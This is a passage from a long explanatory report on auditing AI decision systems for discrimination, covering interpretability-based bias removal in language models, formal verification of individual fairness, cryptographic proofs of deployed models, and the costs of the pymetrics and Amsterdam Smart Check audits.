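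The researchers also tested proxies for race by replacing the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, signalled Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory signalled white ones. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit removed most of that gap too. A college can also signal other things, but an edit derived from race in unrelated scenarios would be unlikely to remove a gap that came only from prestige or region. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a model treats some other résumé detail as a clue to race, which swapping names cannot reveal.

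The edit had modest side effects. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by less than half a point for two models, by 1.1 points for a third and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Average acceptance rates in settings without bias moved by at most 1.8%. The study covered only two racial groups and two sexes, its prompts usually lacked a full job description, and the researchers could not edit the commercial models because they lacked the weights. Equal interview rates for matched résumés also don't show that a model picks the best candidates.

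### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Karvonen and Marks knew in advance which characteristics to neutralize. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), however, introduced SHIFT, a method for removing unwanted signals that nobody has specified beforehand.

Researchers trained a classifier based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses. Validation on similar records could not have shown whether the classifier had learned gender or profession, because it would have scored equally well either way.

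Single activations seldom have a clear meaning, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a much longer list:

activations = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant + error

Researchers call each direction v a feature of the model, and most of the strengths f are zero for any given text. The team found 67 features that affected the classifier's answers. They read the passages that activated each one most strongly and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted feminine language in women's biographies. They then set the strengths of those 55 to zero.

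The resulting classifier was tested on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Half of them belonged to groups missing from its training data, which made this a demanding test on new inputs. In the third column, 50% is ideal because the classifier's answers then reveal nothing about gender.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy for worst-served group |
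|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although nobody used balanced data to choose what to remove. The method relied on human judgement about what was relevant instead of better records, which makes it attractive when the available labels are biased. But the profession labels in this experiment were correct. At St George's, a reviewer would have had to separate signs of merit from signs of the panel's taste, which is harder than recognising feminine language.

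Two later papers repeated the experiment. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) improved the result with more specialized autoencoders, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) roughly matched it using a different method to find the features. Both used the same collection of biographies, so they show that the result can be repeated but not that it extends to other decisions.

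### Changing the weights

The edits described so far have to be applied each time the model runs. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) changes the weights instead, so the repair becomes part of the model.

They start with a sentence about someone with a gendered name, such as Alice, and blank out the pronoun. They calculate how training would adjust the weights to make "she" more likely, and how it would adjust them to make "he" more likely. The rest of the sentence is the same in both cases, so subtracting one adjustment from the other isolates the part that concerns gender. A small network learns to compress an adjustment into a single number h, close to 1 for one gender and −1 for the other, and to expand h into a change to all the weights. The repair is then:

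new weights = old weights + α × (change decoded from h)

Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of h and α for each of seven language models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. They kept the combination that best balanced the two pronouns without damaging the model's general use of language.

On sentences held back from training, h separated the genders well in all seven models. To measure the repair, the researchers used StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, and SEAT, which measures associations between groups and stereotyped words. They ranked the methods from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. For gender, the original models averaged 0.17 and GRADIEND averaged 0.46. The best result, 0.88, came from combining GRADIEND with INLP, an older method that repeatedly trains linear probes and removes the directions they find. Results for race and religion were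 much weaker, and no method significantly improved the SEAT scores.

Neither test involves a decision about a person, so we can't tell from them whether a repaired model would treat job applicants more equally. *The GRADIEND Python Package* (2026) extends the comparison to 45 pairs of characteristics, but it also examines only how models encode groups.

### Equal decisions from unequal internals

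Several studies from 2026 examine models whose outputs seem fair. In *Fair Outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B, an open Google model, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of those with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. The name changed 22 decisions, 10 in favour of the Black name and 12 in favour of the white one, so the model easily passed a paired test.

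The researchers then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions. They added this average, multiplied by up to 40, to the model's activations for 32 approved applications with white names, to push them towards the Black versions. In the middle layers, the largest push turned almost all the approvals into denials. Pushing denied applications with Black names the other way rarely produced an approval. As a control, they repeated the test with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect.

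This shows that the direction can affect decisions, but not that it does so in normal use. Swapping a white name for a Black one already moves the activations by about one unit of the average difference, and in the paired test this changed almost nothing. The researchers measured one unit at about 1% of the size of the activations, so a push of 40 units may create a state that never occurs in real applications. The control is also weaker than it looks, because the differences within a race were smaller and so the same multiplier gave a smaller push.

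In Qwen2.5-14B, approvals for applicants with Black names were the easiest to reverse, but in Llama-3.1-8B the pushes mostly made the output incoherent. All the applications were synthetic and followed one template, so the experiment did not test whether the direction works on other kinds of application.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for bias in how three small models represent a person's expertise. They used the average difference in activations between sentences by self-described experts and novices as a direction, and scored other texts by how far they lay along it. Stating a person's race, sex or income could shift this score, though the pattern differed between models.

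They checked the direction on new inputs by applying it to 111 résumés. In the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, pushing the model towards "expert" raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it towards "novice" lowered the rate to 24.8%. They found no significant difference in hiring rates between demographic groups when the model was not pushed. The meaning of the score is less certain in Llama-3-8B, where rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones.

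Internal and external measurements agreed better in a larger study. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models that had been further trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The researchers also compared Olmo-3-32B before and after this training. By the final layer, the training had shifted the internal contribution of being female or Black towards hiring, and that of being disabled against it. They did not remove these contributions to see whether the decisions changed, so the agreement suggests but does not prove that the shifts caused the differences in selection.

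An auditor who finds an internal difference should therefore treat it as a warning, vary the prompt and the applications, and report discrimination only if the decisions change.

### How much access should auditors get?

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about untested inputs. An auditor with access to gradients can find failures that guesswork would miss. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the weights, an auditor can trace a fault to part of the model, retrain the model to see whether a suppressed bias returns, and sometimes attempt formal verification, a proof that covers every input. They add that a weak audit may do harm if it persuades regulators to trust a faulty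 system.

Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- **Remote access:** auditors send their code to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the results without releasing the weights.
- **Secure rooms:** auditors work at the developer's site, much as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.
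- **Legal duties:** contracts and regulations punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

These answer much of the objection, since a company already trusts employees who may later join a competitor. They don't remove the risk entirely, because some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that making remote access both flexible and secure is an unsolved problem.

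In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit for source code, which Kleinberg and colleagues also thought was not enough without running the program. It is a weaker argument against access to weights and activations, because these allow experiments that code and queries do not.

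A more serious objection is that the tools are immature. When Tripathy and Buckmann applied sparse autoencoders to their mortgage model, they found no feature for race, even though their other experiments indicated that the model represented it. An auditor who relied on the method of Marks and colleagues might have cleared that model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because query results reflect how the system behaves and query access carries less risk than stronger access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more than that.

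For discrimination audits, the most useful addition may be access to documents and data, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. Wang and colleagues could look for a cause of the penalty on disabled candidates because Olmo-3's developers had published its training data. In the safety-related part of that data, examples that supported equal treatment were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. In the health-care case, the bias came from the decision to predict cost instead of illness. An auditor would have seen that choice in a description of the training label, but even a perfect reading of the weights would have shown only that the model predicted costs well.

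## Can the absence of discrimination be proved for every input?

Even thousands of paired tests can miss a few pairs that the model treats differently. Formal verification instead treats the model as a set of equations and tries to determine whether a discriminatory pair exists anywhere among the possible inputs. For small networks that use tabular data, software can now often determine this, and it usually finds that such pairs exist.

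### The property

Researchers call the property individual fairness. Let f(x) be the model's decision on application x, and let εᵢ be a permitted difference in feature i. The model is individually fair if the following holds for every two possible applications x and x′:

if x and x′ differ in a protected attribute, and |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every other feature i, then f(x) = f(x′)

When every ε is zero, the two applications must match in everything except the protected attribute. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020) stresses that individual fairness is a worst-case condition. A single pair of similar applications treated differently refutes it, whereas a gap in selection rates is an average over many people.

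With a tolerance above zero, a lender can fail the test even if it ignores race. The tolerance is meant to keep a difference of one dollar in income from excusing a different decision. But if the lender approves everyone who earns at least $30,000, a white applicant with $30,000 and a Black applicant with $29,999 still get different decisions. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, note that such counterexamples are inevitable whenever a decision depends on a continuous feature. They adopt a remedy from Athavale and colleagues, which counts a pair only if the model is sufficiently confident about one of the two decisions.

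### A proof by hand

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, give an example small enough to solve on paper. A network decides whom to hire from an interview score a (1 to 5), years of experience b (0 to 5) and sex m (1 for a man, 0 for a woman):

unit 1 = max(0, 2a + 0.5m + 1.2b)

unit 2 = max(0, −0.2a + 0.7m + 0.4b)

score = 0.2 × unit 1 − unit 2

The network hires anyone with a score above zero. There are 30 combinations of a and b, so there are 30 pairs of a woman and a man who are otherwise identical.

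A unit is "on" when the sum inside its brackets is positive, and "off" when the maximum replaces that sum with zero. Once we know which units are on, the score is an ordinary linear formula. Unit 1 is always on, because a is at least 1. The sum in unit 2 is 0.7 higher for a man than for the matching woman, so the unit can't be on for her and off for him. That leaves three cases:

| Unit 2 | Pairs | Woman's score | Man's score | Pairs with different decisions |
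|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off for both | 2 | 0.4a + 0.24b | 0.4a + 0.24b + 0.1 | 0 |
| On for the man only | 9 | 0.4a + 0.24b | 0.6a − 0.16b − 0.6 | 1 |
| On for both | 19 | 0.6a − 0.16b | 0.6a − 0.16b − 0.6 | 5 |

In the bottom row, the man always scores 0.6 less than the woman, so the decisions differ when her score is above 0 but no higher than 0.6. This happens at an interview score of 1 with one to three years of experience, and at a score of 2 with four or five years. The only other pair with different decisions has an interview score of 1 and no experience, which gives the woman 0.4 and the man exactly 0. In all six pairs the network hires the woman and rejects the man, so it is not individually fair. The same working also proves that the man and the woman get the same decision in every pair with an interview score of 3 or more.

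### From two units to thousands

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) automated this reasoning with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver is given two copies of a network and searches for two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute but receive opposite decisions. Any such pair is a counterexample, and if the solver establishes that none exists, it has proved that the network does not discriminate in this way.

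Each unit can be on or off, so n units can create up to 2ⁿ cases. That is about 10¹⁵ cases for 50 units and 10⁹⁰ for 300. A solver can discard many of them, as we did above, but usually too many remain to check. Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks with at most about 300 units, trained on bank marketing, credit and census data. Given 30 hours per network, the solver reached an answer for only one.

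They then divided the possible inputs into regions and, within each region, removed the units that were always off. This settled 19 of the 25 networks in 30 minutes each. All 19 had counterexamples and the other six remained undecided, so the method proved none of the networks fair, as Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *Correct-By-Construction*. Finding one counterexample is also much easier than mapping all of them. For 11 of the 12 census networks, the tool resolved fewer than 1% of the regions in the time allowed.

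Kim and colleagues avoid most of the case-splitting by calculating bounds. In the hiring example, for men with interview scores of 4 or 5, unit 1 is at least 8.5 and unit 2 is at most 1.9, so the final score is at least 0.2 × 8.5 − 1.9 = −0.2. This bound is too loose to prove that the network hires them all, because it assumes no experience in unit 1 and five years in unit 2. If the program carries each bound forward as a formula in a and b, the two uses of b partly cancel and the minimum rises to 1.0. The matching women score at least 1.49. The network therefore hires everyone in this region, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs. Where the bounds include zero, the program splits the region and tries again. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, the wider field of network verification also scaled up by combining bounds with splitting.

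FairQuant, the resulting tool, found counterexamples in all 32 networks that Kim and colleagues tested, including the 25 from the earlier study. It also calculated what share of the possible inputs it could certify as fair:

| Training data | Features | Networks | Units | Longest time | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 8 | 18–300 | 71 seconds | 84–96% | 4–16% |
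| German credit | 20 | 5 | 9–124 | 32 seconds | 33–99.8% | 0.2–67% |
| Census income | 13 | 12 | 10–200 | 8 minutes | 19–91% | 9–81% |
| Criminal justice | 6 | 7 | 24–10,000 | 101 seconds | 97–98% | 0% |

The number of units seems to matter less than the number of features. The tool fully resolved a network with 10,000 units and six features, but left 81% of possible inputs undecided for one with 128 units and 13 features. Some of the undecided share results from the tool's design, because it stops splitting a small region once it finds a counterexample there. The percentages weight every possible input equally, so they are not shares of real applicants.

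### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Zhao and colleagues extended this kind of measurement to tree ensembles, which include Rotterdam's fraud model. Each tree divides the inputs into boxes, and people who fall in the same box in every tree get the same decision, so comparing combinations of boxes is enough. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of trees. Fifty trees with eight boxes each, the size used in their experiments, have up to 8⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵, though most are empty. Their program keeps an upper and a lower bound on the fair share as it runs, so an auditor can stop early and still have a valid result.

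Another approach certifies the model's treatment of one person at a time. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested two census networks, with 24 and 50 hidden units. With no tolerance on the other features, they could certify 89% and 87% of the people tested, in under a second each. With a tolerance of 0.05, the shares fell to 69% and 71%. With 0.10, they fell to 22% and 27%, and the time per person rose to 5.5 and 99 seconds. The cut-off problem described above probably explains part of this fall, since a wider tolerance brings more people within reach of the decision boundary. NNV3 can't yet handle attention, the mechanism large language models depend on.

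Since most networks fail verification, some researchers try to build fair ones instead. Zhang and Sun start training from a network that a verifier has proved fair, a step that took between 2 and 38 minutes. They then update the weights in a way designed to keep the network fair. Their central theorem concerns the expected update, and they limit the chance of larger deviations but don't rule them out, so a strict guarantee would still require verifying the finished network. *SMiLE* (2025) enforces fairness over all inputs during training. On three datasets, its networks were more accurate than those of an earlier method, CertiFair, and at least as fair.

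*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for repairing an existing network so that it is provably fair around a chosen set of inputs. In tests on four full datasets, the method reduced unfairness by 96%, compared with 71% for the best rival method. The proof applies only around the chosen inputs, and the 96% reduction was measured rather than proved.

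### Proofs about a population

A verifier can also prove a statement about selection rates, but the proof depends on an assumption about who applies. If all 30 combinations in the hiring example are equally common among women and men, the network hires 28 of 30 women and 22 of 30 men, a ratio of 79%. If nobody with an interview score below 3 applies, the same network hires everyone and the ratio is 100%.

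*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) calls this assumption a population model, meaning a probability distribution over applicants, and suggests that a government agency could publish an official one based on census data. This would at least prevent each firm from choosing its own. The choice of model can change the verdict. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) tested an early verifier, FairSquare, on 39 combinations of small programs and population models. When the population model treated applicants' features as independent of one another, every verdict FairSquare reached was "fair". When the model included realistic correlations, FairSquare found many programs unfair, including several decision trees that did not use applicants' sex. A population proof can therefore detect proxies only if the population model includes the correlations that make them proxies.

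FairSquare was also slow. After 900 seconds on one decision tree, it had narrowed the ratio of selection rates only to between 0.70 and 0.88, which left open whether the tree met the required minimum of 0.85. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) introduced VeriFair, which samples from the population model and accepts a chance of error, at most one in ten billion in its tests. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021), FairSquare failed on all six standard networks tested and VeriFair succeeded on all six. The 2021 paper's own method took under a second per network and was about 62 times faster than VeriFair on average. But these comparisons assumed that features were independent, so that a postcode carried no information about race, and they could not have detected discrimination by proxy.

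### What a proof leaves out

A developer can satisfy individual fairness with zero tolerance just by deleting the protected attribute, since applications that differed only in that attribute become identical. In the earlier surname example, a model trained without the attribute would provably meet this standard for every input while keeping 81% of the penalty against group B.

Proving individual fairness, like running a paired test, requires no labels, so biased labels can't distort the proof. But the proof doesn't show that any decision is correct. For example, a network that rejects everyone is individually fair.

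For text and images, it is unclear what a verifier should prove. In a table, race is one column, and changing it produces a specific second applicant to compare with the first. A résumé can signal race in many ways, and there is no agreed rule for turning it into the résumé of an otherwise identical person of another race. A developer can prove that a model gives the same answer for every name on a fixed list, but the proof covers only that list. Proving that small numerical changes to the input don't affect the answer doesn't help, because altering every pixel of a photograph by a tiny amount won't change the person's apparent race.

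### Proving which model is in use

A proof applies to one set of weights, and a provider might not deploy the model that an auditor certified. Publishing the weights would let anyone check, but companies usually want to keep them secret. Cryptography can allow the check while keeping the weights secret.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, and the provider cannot later find different weights that match it. The provider can then issue zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a reader that a statement about the committed weights is true without revealing anything else about them. Two statements are needed:

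1. The committed model has the fairness property.
2. The committed model produced this decision from this application.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, built a system for the first statement that certifies individual fairness. According to Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, it can handle only about 100 parameters, because the work grows exponentially with the number of units. Their own system, PANDA, calculates bounds much as FairQuant does and proves that the calculation was correct. For an image classifier with 2.9 million parameters, PANDA took just under four minutes to prove that small changes to one input would not alter the answer, and checking the proof took about ten seconds. The same calculation without secrecy takes under half a second.

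PANDA's guarantee is narrower than a full fairness proof. It covers only inputs close to one given input, so each applicant would need a separate proof, and it applies to a version of the network with rounded numbers. Zhong and colleagues also timed a simplified implementation that omits the steps needed for full secrecy. They expect those steps to increase the running time by only a small constant factor.

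Other systems prove group fairness. *FairZK* (2025) reports a proof in 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. The proof uses the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, which Zhong and colleagues say gives weaker bounds. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the provider commits to both a model and a dataset, then proves the group statistics on that dataset. The result is less informative if the dataset is unrepresentative.

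The second statement is not about fairness, so a provider can prove it even for a language model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B. Proving one run took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.4 seconds. At that speed, proving 1,000 one-word screening decisions would take about four and a half days on one machine. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites 150 seconds per token, or word fragment, for the slightly larger Llama-3 8B, so proving a 100-token explanation would take over four hours. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and finds that attention is the slowest part.

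The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to a run in about 6 milliseconds and takes 12 milliseconds to check. But its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and they reveal some of the weights.

These proofs could make ordinary audits more useful. If an auditor measures selection rates on a committed model, and the provider can later prove that the same model made a given decision, a rejected applicant would know that the audit covered the model that rejected them. Proving every decision takes a lot of computation, but it may be practical to prove a random sample, or only the decisions that people challenge.

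## What does an independent audit cost, and who pays?

Running thousands of test cases through a model costs very little, but an audit also needs skilled people, trustworthy data and the owner's cooperation, which are still expensive. In 2020 Northeastern University agreed to audit the hiring company pymetrics for $104,465, under a contract that is now public. The price covered about four months' work on one product.

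### The parts of the bill

| Part | What makes it grow | Has it become cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Number of test cases | Yes, greatly |
| Expert time | Number of different systems and questions | Partly, where software does the standard calculations |
| Access and legal terms | Number of organizations to negotiate with | Little sign of it |
| Data on protected attributes | Number of people in the test | Little sign of it |
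| Better labels | Number of cases to reassess | Little sign of it |
| Repetition | Number of updates | Only as far as the other parts have |

The researchers who sent matched CVs to British hospitals in the early 1990s got only 23 comparisons. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, which produced about 465,000 decisions.

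Labels cost far more than queries. Suppose a query costs one cent and an expert paid $60 an hour takes 15 minutes to reassess an application. An auditor comparing selection rates among 3,140 applicants, enough to detect a five-percentage-point gap between two groups of equal size, would spend $31 on queries. Having the expert reassess the same applications would cost $47,100. A language model could relabel them for much less, but the auditor would then have to check the new labels for bias too.

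If data on protected attributes wasn't collected at the start, it can be impossible to buy later. In the pymetrics records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, race was missing for about 60% of applicants, and the researchers had no names from which to guess it. They had enough data to test only 772 of 1,746 job positions for effects on Black applicants.

Getting access takes more time than money, as journalists found when they spent two years obtaining Rotterdam's fraud model. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted data access and disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor as frequent obstacles.

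Software has cut some of the expert time that audits require. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program that runs the tests New York City requires of hiring tools. They work for Eticas, which sells audits, so they have an interest in presenting automation as useful. They still list data requirements and data reliability among the problems that remained. A program that instantly calculates a ratio of selection rates can't verify that the employer supplied the right records.

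A repeat audit can cost almost as much as the original. Northeastern's contract required the team to delete pymetrics' data within 24 hours of the project's completion date, and barred them from using it outside the agreement, even to continue the project. These terms protected applicants and trade secrets, but they also meant that anyone auditing the next version would have to negotiate access again.

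### The pymetrics audit

Applicants to pymetrics' clients play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to recognise applicants who play like the client's successful employees. The company said it released a model only if the model passed the four-fifths rule on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex.

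Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the Northeastern team checked this in the summer of 2020. pymetrics gave them its source code and eight notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. One was a blank template and the other seven came from completed projects for clients. The team had the full data for only one project. They kept their planned tests secret from the company and set out to answer five questions:

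1. **Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?** The team read the code and found that it did, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups.
2. **Do the models use race or sex as an input?** They did not. The training data also contained no obvious proxies, such as zip codes.
3. **Can a client trick the system into releasing a biased model?** The team fed it manipulated data about a client's employees. Each time, the software either found a model that passed or refused to continue.
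4. **Can a pymetrics employee release a biased model, by mistake or on purpose?** Nothing in the software prevented it. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the team considered a reasonable safeguard.
5. **Does the preparation of the data distort the fairness test?** pymetrics filled gaps in a player's results with the median for all players, and some groups had more gaps than others. The team filled the gaps in the test data by other methods, and the model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

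Wilson, Mislove and colleagues conclude in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that pymetrics passed their audit, subject to stated limits. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or how pymetrics checked its models after release. They also assumed the company had given them representative code and data, although they watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the process matched what they had been given.

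One concern remained open. The team could not directly check whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. pymetrics told them that over 75% of players answered its questions about race and sex, and supplied an internal study suggesting that those who answered were not unusual. (The much lower share in the later records may reflect the fact that employers could forbid pymetrics to ask.)

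Bommasani and colleagues later studied 4.2 million real applications from December 2018 to December 2022. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when they tested each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed both the four-fifths rule and a significance test for Black applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

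The two studies are compatible. The Northeastern team confirmed that pymetrics tested its models on a reference group before release, but a model can pass that test and still fail on the people who apply. A mismatch between the reference group and the applicants is a plausible cause, though some clients also had customized models that the audit did not cover. Either way, an applicant could learn very little from the 2020 pass about the model that would score them.

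### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to test a model itself before relying on it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which would replace caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

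The developers chose an interpretable model, gave it 15 features that did not include sex, age or nationality, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee that represents welfare recipients, did not approve it, arguing in March 2022 that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

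The training labels came from earlier investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the city got better ones. It ran the model on about 11 months of recent applications, and experts reinvestigated those that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model's results differed by nationality:

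| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city judged fairness by the second row, because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. By that measure the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. An official who looked only at the third row would have concluded that the model was harsher on Dutch applicants. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

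To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western nationals who had warranted investigation and non-Western nationals who had not, and less weight to everyone else. On the same test data, this almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

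In mid-2023 the city let the reweighted model screen all incoming applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted it. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of investigations, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed.

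Amsterdam announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. The city's entry for the model in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, marks the model as out of use but still lists more equal treatment and better accuracy among its advantages.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the city's spending at "hundreds of thousands of euros" over several years. That figure seems to cover the whole project, so the testing alone must have cost less. The repaired model had looked fair on old applications, and the city found out that it wasn't only by paying for another round of checks on new ones.

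### Does auditing cancel the savings from automation?

Whether an audit costs more than automation saves depends mostly on how many decisions the audit covers. If an audit costs A and automation saves s per decision, the audit cancels the savings only when it covers no more than A/s decisions. Only then is it true, as critics of audits often argue, that an organization might as well keep its human reviewers.

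In the pymetrics case, A was $104,465. Suppose the software saves five minutes per application for a recruiter who earns $30 an hour, so that s is $2.50. The break-even point is then $104,465 / $2.50, or about 42,000 applications. pymetrics handled roughly a million a year, so an annual audit at that price would have used up about 4% of the savings. A single audit spread over all 4.2 million applications in the later study costs 2.5 cents per application.

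The objection is much stronger for a small user. The average employer in the study received about 27,000 applications over the four years, or 6,700 a year. At $2.50 per application, automation would save it about $16,800 a year, far less than the price of the Northeastern audit. If each of pymetrics' 555 models had needed its own audit at full price, the total would have been $58 million, or about $14 per application, enough to pay a recruiter to spend nearly half an hour on each one.

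So an audit is affordable when many employers share it, but in the pymetrics results, pooling every employer's applicants made the gap for Black applicants look acceptable and hid the positions where it was large. This problem is mainly in the analysis, and it costs little to fix. Once a vendor has recorded applicants' race and sex, a program can compare selection rates for every position as easily as for the total. An expert could examine the shared code once and then investigate only the positions that the program flags.

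Amsterdam had far fewer decisions to spread its costs over. If it spent as much as €1 million, the top of the reported range, that would be about €29 for each of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, but still only five months of the projected savings. The city never made those savings because the model did not work well enough, which it learned through testing. Without the tests, Amsterdam might have kept paying for a system that produced extra investigations and few extra findings.

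These comparisons leave out the harm to people wrongly rejected or investigated, which doesn't appear in the organization's accounts. They also assume that human review has no audit costs, which is true only because organizations rarely test their staff.

### When the audited company pays

In both cases, the organization that built the model also paid for the tests. New York's law similarly requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission the independent audit themselves, as the Ada Lovelace Institute explains. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason not to upset the client, who can look for another auditor if they dislike the first one's standards.

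Wilson and colleagues considered working for free. They decided against it because few academics or journalists could afford to follow their example, and because graduate students would have done much of the work unpaid. They accepted pymetrics' money under several conditions:

- pymetrics paid the university, not the individual auditors.
- It paid in three instalments, all of which arrived before the team delivered its findings.
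- The university kept control of the report and could publish bad results. pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft for trade secrets and to start fixing any problems.
- The team published the contract, so that anyone could check the terms.

Wilson adds in *Algorithm Audits* that he had to sign an agreement not to take a job with any of pymetrics' competitors. Such a clause protects the client's secrets, but it could seriously burden someone who audits several companies in one industry.

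The conditions made it difficult for pymetrics to buy a false result but did less to stop it from influencing the questions. A company could get a favourable audit from an honest auditor by narrowing what the auditor examines. Pymetrics had chosen the fairness standard, and the auditors agreed not to challenge it. They also left out the annual checks on released models, where the later study suggests an auditor might have found the most. There is no sign that either side set these limits to hide anything, and a team of four with four months had to leave something out.

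Commercial audits can be even narrower. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) covers a pymetrics tool. The auditor's task is to give an opinion on pymetrics' own assertions about its bias tests, and pymetrics is responsible for the accuracy of the documents. BABL AI's 2025 audit for Harver, which now owns pymetrics, describes the task in almost the same words. Both reports mention the "absence of generally accepted standards" for auditing algorithms.

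Without standards, buyers can't easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) compares three vendors that all said they had undergone an AI audit. pymetrics hired computer scientists to test its engineering, HireVue hired consultants to assess bias and validity, and Humanly had an outside firm check its chatbot's vocabulary for problematic language.

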